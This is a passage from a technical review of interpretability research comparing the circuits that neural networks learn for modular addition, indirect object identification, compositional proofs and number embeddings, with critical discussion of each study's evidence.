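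The first factor sets the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart a and b are. The second sets its direction, at half the sum of the two angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 5 and 9 is at 210°, halfway between the centre and the edge, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30°, on the edge. Both pairs add up to 2 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. Doubling the angle gives the same result for both ends of a line, since 30° becomes 60° and 210° becomes 420°, which is also 60°.

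In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the MLP doubles the midpoint's angle. Each neuron responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in a particular direction, and raises the logits of answers at about twice that angle. The neurons' preferred directions are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so the sum of their contributions approximates an integral that is exactly proportional to the cosine the network needs. In the main network they studied, the approximation was off by 3 to 5%. They then repeated the analysis on 151 networks that differed only in random seed. In 100 of these, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched, and within that group the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

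The resulting logit is the Clock's logit with an extra factor:

logit(c) ∝ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For 5 + 9 on the clock face, the factor is |cos(60°)| = 0.5. The answer 2 still has the highest logit, but it is only 0.5, against 0.43 for its neighbours. When a and b differ by 6, as in 2 + 8, the factor is 0. The midpoint is then at the centre of the circle, so every answer gets the same logit and the model has to use other frequencies to tell the answers apart.

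With twelve hours, adding more Pizzas is not enough, because the factor is 0 for these pairs at every odd frequency, and an even frequency can't distinguish an answer from the one six hours away. Zhong and colleagues found a variant in their network that works, which they call an accompanying pizza. It places the numbers on a circle at twice the original frequency, then reads off the answer at the original frequency with the sign reversed. For 2 + 8, both numbers are at 120°, so their midpoint is on the edge of the circle at 120°. Reversing the sign favours the opposite direction, 300°, which is the position of 10 at the original frequency.

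When p is prime, as in these experiments, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and each frequency is weak for different pairs. The fixed-attention network had six circles, including three accompanying ones. When the researchers kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles and 100% with all six.

### Changing the architecture changes the algorithm

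To find out what decides between the two algorithms, Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary and fixed attention:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Here M is the attention pattern the network computes, J is the uniform pattern, and α is the attention rate. They trained many transformers with α drawn at random between 0 and 1, and classified them with two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so it should respond to both in the same way. Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the right answer depends on a − b. The original fixed-attention network scored 99% on gradient symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, and the ordinary transformer scored 33% and 0.85.

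In one-layer networks with a width of 128, low attention rates produced Pizzas and high rates produced Clocks, with a clear transition. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. A network can also use some of its circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas, which may be what happens near the transition.

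The task and the table of sums were the same throughout, so the architecture must have made the difference. But the result covers only a minority of the networks, because Zhong and colleagues left out any whose embeddings were not almost perfectly circular. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. The embeddings of the rest formed lines or more complicated curves. Some of these shapes may be several circles that the plotting method mixed together, but the researchers left these networks for later work.

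Two networks that use the same algorithm may use different frequencies. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained four networks on addition modulo 113 with different seeds. One used frequencies 16, 30 and 56, and another used 11, 12 and 18. Nothing in the task favours either set. When the modulus is prime, relabelling every number x as x times a non-zero constant preserves the rules of addition, and a suitable constant turns any non-zero frequency into any other. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) also proves that any non-zero frequencies can work in a network with one hidden layer. If the weights are set to cosines at those frequencies with random phases, the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1 as it gets wider.

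### Two explanations of the same kind of network

Modular addition is a special case of group multiplication. The elements of a group might be the shifts of a clock hand or the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Multiplying two elements means doing one and then the other.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve all these problems in the same way, by turning each element into a matrix from one of the group's irreducible representations. The network multiplies the matrices for a and b, and gives the highest logit to the c whose matrix matches the product. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the procedure reduces to the Clock algorithm. The random seed affects which representations a network uses, just as it affects which frequencies a network uses in modular addition.

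This formula explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the logits of eight networks trained on modular addition, but only 59% for a network trained on rearrangements of five items. Even so, removing the unexplained part of that network's logits did not hurt its performance, while removing the explained part caused performance to collapse.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and reached a different explanation. They found circuits based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. For example, all the rearrangements that move the card in place 3 to place 2 form a coset. If the first rearrangement does that, and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 5, together they move the card in place 3 to place 5. This cuts the 120 possible answers to 24,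 and with a few more facts like it, the network can identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

Here, two groups of researchers described similar networks in different terms, whereas the difference between Clock and Pizza came from a change in the training setup. The two descriptions also overlap. Whether a rearrangement moves a card from place 3 to place 2 is one entry in its permutation matrix, a grid of zeros and ones that records where each card goes. One of the representations that Chughtai and colleagues identified in their network, the "standard" one, is this matrix with a constant part removed. The same activations can therefore carry coset membership and belong to that representation, and removing them would damage the network on either account. Ablation shows that the network needs this information, but not how the network uses it.

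### A shared abstract algorithm

In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these circuits are versions of a single strategy. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller ones. For example, a clock face has modulus 12, which is 3 × 4, so you can find 5 + 9 on it from the sum's remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Both remainders are 2. The numbers on the clock that leave remainder 2 after division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave remainder 2 after division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. The answer is 2, the only number in both lists.

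Each of these lists is a coset. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so there are no useful cosets to intersect. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, whose members a neuron treats as similar rather than identical. At frequency 17, for example, numbers that are 7 apart sit next to each other on the circle, so a neuron centred on 0 responds almost as strongly to 7 and 52 as to 0, a little less to 14 and 45, and so on until its response falls to zero. The set of numbers it responds to is an approximate coset.

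The abstract algorithm picks a few frequencies at random, gives each one neurons that respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer, and adds up their contributions. No single frequency identifies the answer, but very few numbers score well on all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, for a modulus of 59, five random frequencies are enough to give a 90% probability that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by more than a tenth of its own value. Seven are enough for a modulus ten times as large.

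Clock and Pizza both fit this template. In each, most first-layer neurons respond to a wave in *a* plus a wave of the same frequency in *b*, and the circuits differ in how the network processes the two waves together. The coset circuits also fit, because an exact coset is a special case of an approximate one. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures and compile into quite different machine code.

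They tested the idea on transformers and on plain MLP networks with one to four layers, across many seeds, training settings and moduli. In the MLP networks, they could replace the neurons in every layer with fitted sine waves and still get perfect accuracy in a large share of settings. The same worked for transformers, provided the layers after the first could also contain waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, all the architectures tended to favour frequencies that produce exact cosets.

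The evidence that these networks use waves is good. The claim about cosets adds less than it appears to, because any neuron that responds to a wave of this kind responds to an approximate coset by definition. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is short because the definition is so powerful. The number of frequencies isn't universal. A one-layer network without a trainable embedding learns all the available frequencies, 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second layer reduces this to a few, and the researchers don't know why. For rearrangements, they rely on Stander and colleagues' findings rather than their own experiments, and they conjecture that the result extends to other groups.

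### How different are the Clock and the Pizza?

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, largely the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further and claims that the Clock does not arise naturally at all. They downloaded one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and looked at all the neurons of a given frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the flat disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. They then trained hundreds more networks. Those with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention again looked much alike. Only the network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, differed. Its neurons' inputs formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps a and b separate.

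This is strong evidence that the two kinds of transformer have much in common, but it doesn't show that they are the same. In their appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rate the difference as "subtle" when they compare where the neurons respond most strongly, but "very strong" when they compare gradient symmetricity, a measure introduced by Zhong and colleagues. They also report that ordinary attention acts as a weak nonlinearity and gives a few neurons the waves in a + b that a Clock would have. A trained Clock network is therefore probably better described as a Pizza with some multiplication added than as a pure example of either. The two kinds of network also had different learning rates and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so attention may not explain all of the remaining difference.

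A network's logits are a poor guide to which algorithm it uses. Yip and colleagues studied a fixed-attention network, which should use the Pizza algorithm, and found that the Clock formula fitted its logits better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. The Clock formula fitted better because most neurons also had a weaker component at twice their main frequency. This component's contribution has the same formula as the accompanying pizza, and it fills in the logits where the Pizza factor is close to zero.

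*Probability-Signature Dynamics* constructs a network whose neurons only add a wave in a to a wave in b and set negative totals to zero, so they never multiply the inputs. But because the phases of the two waves are independent, the dependence on a − b averages out, and the logits approach the Clock formula as the network gets wider. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the network was adding angles by multiplication.

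The shape of the waves can also vary. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) models trained networks with idealised weights that follow either a cosine or a square wave, which jumps between two values. It proves that three combinations of these waves, including one with only square waves, reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows.

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, observe that a network trained on addition modulo 97 places the 97 possible answers on a circle in two dimensions. A general theory of classifiers, called neural collapse, predicts that the network would instead spread them out as far as it can, which takes 96 dimensions. They attribute the circle to the task's symmetry, which makes it possible, and to weight decay, which favors it. Spreading the answers out improves the training loss by an amount that stays bounded as the number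 of answers grows, whereas using a circle reduces the weight penalty by an amount that grows in proportion to that number. Above a certain strength of weight decay, the circle therefore gives the lower total loss. This theory compares only one circle with the fully spread arrangement, so it can't explain why most networks use several circles. McCracken and colleagues found that single-frequency solutions were rare and appeared only at the edge of the settings they searched.

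### What the task determines

Whether the task determines the circuit depends on how much detail "the circuit" includes. If it means only the function computed, the answer is trivially yes, because any two networks with perfect accuracy compute the same function. The task also largely explains why the networks use waves, since the addition table has the same kind of shift symmetry that favored sines and cosines for the months. But the task doesn't determine how the network combines the two inputs, which varies with attention and width, or which frequencies it uses, which for a prime modulus depends on the random seed.

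Any two circuits can be made to agree by describing them more loosely. McCracken and colleagues, for instance, place their abstract algorithm at Marr's computational level. That seems too high, because networks that solve the same problem automatically agree at that level. Their account is more interesting as a claim about the algorithmic level, where it could have been wrong. It rules out a lookup table and correctly predicts how the number of frequencies grows in the networks it covers.

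How much detail a description needs depends on its purpose. Knowing that a network combines a few frequencies is enough to explain why it correctly answers sums it never saw in training. Predicting which sums it will get wrong when some of its circles are missing takes more detail. The errors of a network that uses the Pizza algorithm cluster at particular values of a − b, while the ordinary transformer that Zhong and colleagues studied showed no such pattern. Two networks could therefore share an abstract algorithm and still need different explanations for their mistakes.

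### What does not carry over to natural text

These experiments can't show how the statistics of text shape a circuit, because their training data have almost no statistical patterns beyond the addition rule. In text, some sums are far more common than others, and numbers appear in dates, prices and addresses as well as in arithmetic. Yip and colleagues also trained on the same few thousand pairs 10,000 times, whereas a large language model sees most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. A circuit that needs long repetition and steady weight decay to replace memorisation may form differently in a language model, or not at all.

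A network trained on a single task also doesn't have to share its circuit with other tasks, so training only on a 12-hour clock would not favor a decimal routine like Llama's. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives further evidence of decimal routines in language models. It reports a search, using ordinary addition prompts, for neurons that track the remainder of a sum after division by each number from 2 to 10. The search found several neurons for 10, one each for 2 and 5 (the factors of 10), and almost nothing for the other numbers. The frequencies in a small network with a prime modulus are more or less random, but a language model's apparently depend on how people write numbers (and perhaps on how the tokenizer splits them).

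*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats Llama's shared routine as a reason to trust the model with additions it has not seen, as long as the model keeps using the routine and the routine still controls the output. That condition is hard to meet in a large model, since when Llama answers a question about months wrongly, it has often computed the total correctly. In a small modular network, a researcher can instead check all 3,481 sums.

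## One language task learned alone, in pretraining and after further training

Indirect object identification is the task of continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have looked for the circuit that performs it in a model pretrained on ordinary text, in tiny networks trained only on this task, and in pretrained models trained further with a new objective. They can therefore compare circuits for one language task across very different kinds of training.

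### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). OpenAI released the model in 2019, and it has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between their logits was 3.56.

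To find the circuit, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends directly to a chosen later component while holding the other heads fixed. The replacement activations came from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. The researchers began with the heads that directly affect the logits, then looked for the heads that affect those, and continued back towards the input. They ended up with 26 heads in seven categories:

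| Category | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and write its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and so also locate the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from "John" |
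| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers are removed |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. Heads in layers 0 to 6 (counting from 0) detect that "John" has occurred before, and where. The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, carry this information to the last word. There it changes the queries of the name movers in layers 9 and 10, which then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name.

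The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on a position rather than a name. When the researchers patched in a signal with Mary's position in place of John's, the logit gap fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Patching in the wrong name with the right position reduced the gap only to 1.77.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training explains the two strangest categories of head, though they didn't test this. They think the backup heads may come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favours networks with spare capacity. The negative name movers might make the model's predictions less confident, since next-token training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

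### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. Each uses F, the average logit gap after replacing some heads' activations with their averages on the three-name sentences. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and K is any set of heads in C.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. (This version of faithfulness doesn't subtract the score of an empty circuit.)

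A faithful circuit can still omit part of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, each able to do the whole task. Either one alone is faithful, but removing it from the model leaves the other working. Completeness tests for this by requiring |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set of heads K, so the circuit C and the model M should respond similarly when they lose the same heads.

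The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, too many to test. Random sets and whole categories gave small differences, but a greedy search, which built damaging sets one head at a time, found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. The circuit therefore fails the hardest completeness test. The damaging sets usually mixed heads from several categories, and the researchers couldn't interpret them.

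Minimality requires that for every head v there is some set of heads K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. All 26 heads had an effect of at least 1% of the original gap, which is a low threshold. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, was about as faithful as the full one. It did worse than the full circuit when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole categories, and about as badly in the greedy search.

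The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any one MLP after the first usually left GPT-2 able to do the task, but removing all of these later MLPs together did not. Wang and colleagues did not investigate what they contribute.

Even so, Wang and colleagues used the circuit to correctly predict a weakness. If the model rules out a name because it is repeated, repeating the right name should make the model favor the wrong one more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John's name. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

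### The same task in a network with two heads

A far smaller circuit can solve a simplified version of the task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained networks from scratch on sequences made of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of either name and a second marker. At the second marker, the network had to predict the name that occurred only once. For example, the answer after "John Mary Mary" is "John".

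With six names there are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 sequences, and the vocabulary has eight tokens. The networks had no MLPs or normalisation, and their residual stream was eight numbers wide. Adding a second head to the layer halved the size of each head, so the total number of parameters stayed the same.

A network with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. It identified the names that had appeared but not which one was repeated. In a one-layer network, the final marker's query is the same for every sequence, and each key depends only on a token and its position, so a head can't directly pick out the name that occurs once. If the head treats all names alike and raises the logits of those it attends to, attending to the third position can only raise the wrong name's logit. If it lowers their logits instead, names that aren't in the sequence get the highest logits. The trained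 head attended about equally to the first two names, which explains the 0.5.

Two heads in the same layer reached perfect accuracy. Adhikari compared each head's output with the directions that represent the right and wrong names. The first head's output was closest to their sum, and the second's to the right name minus the wrong one. Adding them gives

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

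For example, if the first head adds 3 to both logits, and the second adds 3 to the right name's logit and subtracts 3 from the wrong one's, the totals are 6 and 0. The cancellation in the trained network was only approximate because the second head's output also pointed partly along the right name and along the sum.

It is less clear how the second head produces the contrast. Adhikari found that it attends to the third position and to whichever of the first two names is not repeated, and concluded that it computes which name is unique. But the limit on queries and keys applies to this head too, so its relative attention to the first two names cannot depend on the third. A head that simply gives some names higher attention scores than others would produce the same pattern on average. When the higher-scoring name occurs once, the head attends to that name, and when the higher-scoring name is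 repeated, the head attends mainly to the third position. When Adhikari replaced all name embeddings with their average, the head attended mostly to the third position, which fits this explanation.

Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, and Adhikari reports no test on held-out ones. The perfect score therefore shows that two heads are enough to fit these sequences, but not that they learned a rule that would work for new pairs of names.

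### Does learning many tasks make the circuit complex?

Adhikari argues that circuits in pretrained models may be overly complex because those models must learn many tasks at once, and that training on a single task reveals simpler mechanisms. The contrast between 26 heads and two seems to support this argument, but Adhikari did not vary the number of tasks, and the two settings differ in many other ways.

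Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers counted heads. Eight of the 26 heads in GPT-2's circuit are backups that matter mainly after other heads have been removed, and a circuit with half the heads was about as faithful.

The task is also harder in natural sentences. The repeated name is always third in Adhikari's sequences, while its position varies in Wang and colleagues' templates. The two-head network relies heavily on position, and its accuracy was only about 70% when Adhikari trained it without positional embeddings. GPT-2 may therefore need some of its extra components to find the repeated name, whatever else it has to learn.

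Depth alone can produce a circuit with several steps. Adhikari also trained a two-layer network, with one head per layer, on the same 60 sequences. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%, while removing it from the values cut accuracy by about 93% and removing it from the keys by only 27%. The second head therefore depended on the first, as GPT-2's name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, although this network learned only one task.

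The best evidence for the argument is that GPT-2's previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads show similar attention patterns on random sequences of repeated tokens, so they probably serve many purposes besides this task. This reuse could explain why GPT-2 has two routes for finding the first "John", when a network built for the task alone might need only one. But reuse could also make a circuit easier to learn, so it doesn't by itself show that other tasks made the circuit more complex than necessary.

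The training objective also differs. Adhikari's networks were trained to predict only the final name, while GPT-2 was trained to predict every next token from a far larger vocabulary. If Wang and colleagues are right about hedging and dropout, the training setup explains ten of GPT-2's heads, and learning many tasks may have played no part in forming them.

To isolate multi-task pressure, an experiment would have to change only the other tasks. Researchers could train several copies of GPT-2 small's architecture from scratch on the same varied set of indirect-object sentences, each seen equally often. The rest of each copy's training text would be meaningless filler, examples of one other task, examples of ten other tasks, or ordinary prose. Researchers would keep the objective, dropout, number of training steps and method of finding circuits the same, and run each condition with several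 random seeds. If the argument is right, the smallest circuit that reaches a given faithfulness should grow as tasks are added. Researchers could then compare tasks that need induction heads with tasks that don't, to find out whether reuse causes the growth.

### From next-token prediction to masked diffusion

Further training allows a more direct comparison, because the models before and after it share an architecture and a starting point. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two models trained to predict the next token with versions that other researchers had converted to masked diffusion. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and can generate several tokens at once. The pairs were Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA.

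Kong and colleagues tested four tasks. Two of them, indirect object identification and greater-than, depend mainly on earlier text. In greater-than, the model has to name a year later than one already mentioned. The other two, Countdown and semantic infilling, depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 6 and 8 with 6 × (8 − 4). In semantic infilling, it supplies a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

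For each task and pair, they took 500 prompts that both models answered correctly. They scored connections with a refinement of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several points between the corrupt and clean inputs. They then kept the 1,000 highest-scoring connections in each model as its circuit. Edge overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also calculated each circuit's average depth, weighting each layer by its score.

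| Task | Pair | Edge overlap | Average layer before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen → Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen → Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen → Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
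| Infilling | Qwen → Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserved the circuit for indirect objects and reorganised the circuits for Countdown and infilling. The circuits' depths support this, since the indirect-object circuit stayed in the later layers while the other two moved about ten layers towards the input. These shifts kept the same direction when the researchers kept anywhere from 50 to 1,000 connections.

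The overlap scores are less persuasive. A score of 0.193 means that Qwen and Dream shared about 324 of their 1,000 connections for indirect objects. They shared more for infilling, about 367, even though the infilling circuit supposedly changed much more.

The scores also depend on how the prompts are corrupted. When Kong and colleagues corrupted the indirect-object sentences by swapping the roles of the two names, the overlap rose from 0.193 to 0.390. In their list of the 30 strongest connections, 20 appear for both LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA. That would imply an overlap of at least 0.25 among the top 50, but they report at most 0.123 for this pair at any size tested. They may have ranked the list differently.

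Ablation gives better evidence that the shared connections matter. Removing them cut accuracy on indirect objects to 28.1%, while removing the same number of random connections outside the shared set left it at 92.4%. In Countdown, removing selected components from layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, compared with 89.4% for the controls. These results show that the shared connections and the selected components contribute to the answers, but not how much of the original mechanism survived.

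A circuit can also stay at the same depth while its components change roles. Kong and colleagues projected the output of influential components onto the vocabulary to see which tokens they favoured. In Qwen and LLaMA, a few components strongly favoured people's names. DiffuLLaMA still had heads associated with names, but several of Dream's most influential components favoured other proper nouns. The evidence for names was spread more widely in both diffusion models. By this measure, DiffuLLaMA kept more of its original mechanism than Dream, although its edge overlap was lower.

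Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute any of these changes to the objective alone, because conversion also brought new training text and a new way of generating answers. A useful control would be to keep training the original model to predict the next token, using the same extra text for the same number of steps.

### Reinforcement learning on compositional proofs

Reinforcement learning changes a model by rewarding its successful answers. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes that much less is known about how reinforcement learning affects a model's ability to combine skills than about how supervised training does. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied the circuits involved, using short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

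The networks had eight layers and about 416 million parameters, and learned nine tasks. Four were atomic, such as proving "p and q" from separate proofs of p and q. The other five combined these steps, as in proving "(p and q) or r". After supervised training, the networks had reinforcement learning on only the combined tasks.

In networks first trained on all nine tasks, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on combined proofs from 44% to 68% with one set of prompt formats and from 47% to 78% with a broader set. Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit for each task and counted the bridge nodes, which are components that belong to the circuit for a combined task but to none of the circuits for its atomic steps. Bridge nodes made up 34% and 16% of the circuits in these networks. They made up at most 5% in networks whose supervised training had covered only atomic or only combined tasks, and accuracy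 in those networks improved less.

This association is based on two groups of networks, and the group with the larger gain in accuracy had the smaller share of bridge nodes. It does not show that reinforcement learning created the bridge nodes, because Sheng and Fu also found many of them in networks that had received only supervised training. Those networks differed from the reinforcement-trained ones in their training data and normalisation, so they do not provide a clean comparison of the same circuit before and after reinforcement learning.

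In a finished network where training had held 75% of the weights at zero, removing all the bridge nodes reduced accuracy on combined proofs from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the atomic steps stayed above 99%. Removing bridge nodes from supervised networks also reduced accuracy on "(p and q) and r" from 99.5% to zero, so at least one combined task relied on such components even without reinforcement learning.

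The atomic circuits remained important too. When Sheng and Fu kept only the components from the relevant atomic circuits, the networks still made about 92% of their target predictions on combined tasks, compared with roughly 30% when they kept random components. This suggests that the networks reuse the atomic circuits and add to them, though it is unknown how much of that pattern existed before reinforcement learning. Sheng and Fu also cite a clearer case of a circuit persisting through further training. Prakash and colleagues reported in 2024 that a circuit for tracking entities survived fine-tuning.

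The networks also offer a rough test of Adhikari's argument, because they share an architecture but differ in how many tasks their supervised training covered. If learning more tasks made circuits larger, the networks trained on all nine tasks should have needed more components for combined proofs than those trained only on the five combined tasks. In the most compact type of circuit, they needed fewer. They used 51% and 67% of the candidate components with the two sets of prompts, while the networks trained on five tasks used 72% and 71%. However, when Sheng and Fu chose the smallest circuit that kept the prediction error within a set limit, the networks trained on nine tasks needed more components at every limit they tried. These networks were also considerably more accurate, so the circuits differed in how well they did the task as well as in size.

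## Number representations: retraining models on altered text

To isolate the effect of the training text, researchers have to train the same network separately on different versions of it. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues did this to find out why language models represent numbers as they do. They also varied the architecture, the optimizer and the tokenizer.

Most of the measurements are of the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3. These embeddings are the inputs to any circuit that does arithmetic on those numbers, though they are not circuits themselves.

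### Peaks in the embeddings and in the raw counts

If the 1,000 embeddings stand in numerical order, each of their dimensions is a sequence of 1,000 values. A Fourier transform describes such a sequence as a sum of waves and measures the strength of each one:

F_ν = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) e^(−2πiνn)

Here e(n) is the embedding of the number n, N is 1,000, and ν is the wave's frequency (1 divided by its period). The power at a frequency is the squared length of F_ν. A peak in power at period 10 means that some part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers, as the last digit does. Researchers call these periodic components Fourier features.

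Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language-trained system they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models with other architectures such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that produce only word embeddings. However, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), an earlier survey of number embeddings, reports that one model, OLMo 2 32B, deviates from the usual wave pattern.

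The same peaks appear without any model. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number occurs in their training corpus and represented each number by that count alone. The Fourier transform of these counts peaked at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people like round numbers and write 30 more often than 29 or 31.

The peaks alone are poor evidence that a model has learned anything about arithmetic, because a table of how often each number appears in text can have them too. They are also weak evidence that different models share a mechanism. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that eight released models agreed perfectly on the 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. Some of that agreement may arise only because all eight learned from text by people who favor round numbers.

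### Why a peak is not enough

Fu and colleagues therefore used a second measure. They trained a linear probe to read n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from the embedding of n, and tested it on numbers they had left out. When T is 10, the remainder is the last digit. They scored the probe with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A probe that guesses at random scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. A probe that gets the last digit right 55% of the time scores 50%.

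To see how the two measures are related, sort the numbers into ten groups by last digit and take the average embedding of each group. Fu and colleagues prove that

tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N

where Φ_T is the total power at period T and its harmonics (for T = 10, the waves that fit a whole number of times into ten numbers). S_B is the scatter between groups, and its trace, tr(S_B), is the average squared distance of the group averages from the overall average. A peak therefore means that the averages differ. It gives no information about S_W, the scatter of numbers around their own group's average. If the groups are wide compared with the gaps between them, they overlap, and a linear probe can't tell them apart.

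The difference may even come from a single group. If numbers ending in 0 are common and the other nine groups are equally rare, the raw frequencies have a peak at period 10, but they don't distinguish numbers ending in 3 from numbers ending in 7.

The proof that a peak isn't sufficient uses embeddings with a single dimension:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

The second term counts how many complete blocks of T come before n. Take T = 10 and A = 1. If B is 0.001, then 127 is at 7.012 and 347 is at 7.034. All the numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, so a probe can read the last digit perfectly. If B is 100, then 127 is at 1,207 and 347 is at 3,407, and the last digits cycle repeatedly from 0 to 9 along the line. A linear probe can divide a line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit, so it gets at most 10.9% of the numbers right. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases,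 because B shifts the average positions of all ten last digits by the same amount.

Conversely, the theorem states that if Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can do better than chance. This is slightly too strong. If the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, −1, 0 and 1, the even and odd numbers have the same average, but a probe that labels values above 0.5 as odd and the rest as even gets three of the four right. The claim does hold for logistic regression, the probe used in the experiments, because its best fit ignores the embedding when Φ_T is zero. For this kind of probe, a peak is necessary but not sufficient.

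A probe's best possible performance depends on the ratio of the two scatters in the best direction. The power alone determines this ratio only to within a factor of (T − 1) · cond(S_W), where cond(S_W) is the largest within-group variance in any direction divided by the smallest. In one of the trained networks, this factor was about 77,000 for the last digit.

### Changing the text

For the data experiments, Fu and colleagues trained a transformer with about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then trained it again from scratch under nine other conditions.

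Some conditions left the text unchanged but limited the model's context. In one set, the researchers cut the text into windows of 64, 8, 4 or 2 tokens. In another, they blocked attention between segments so that each segment contained at most eight numbers, two numbers or one.

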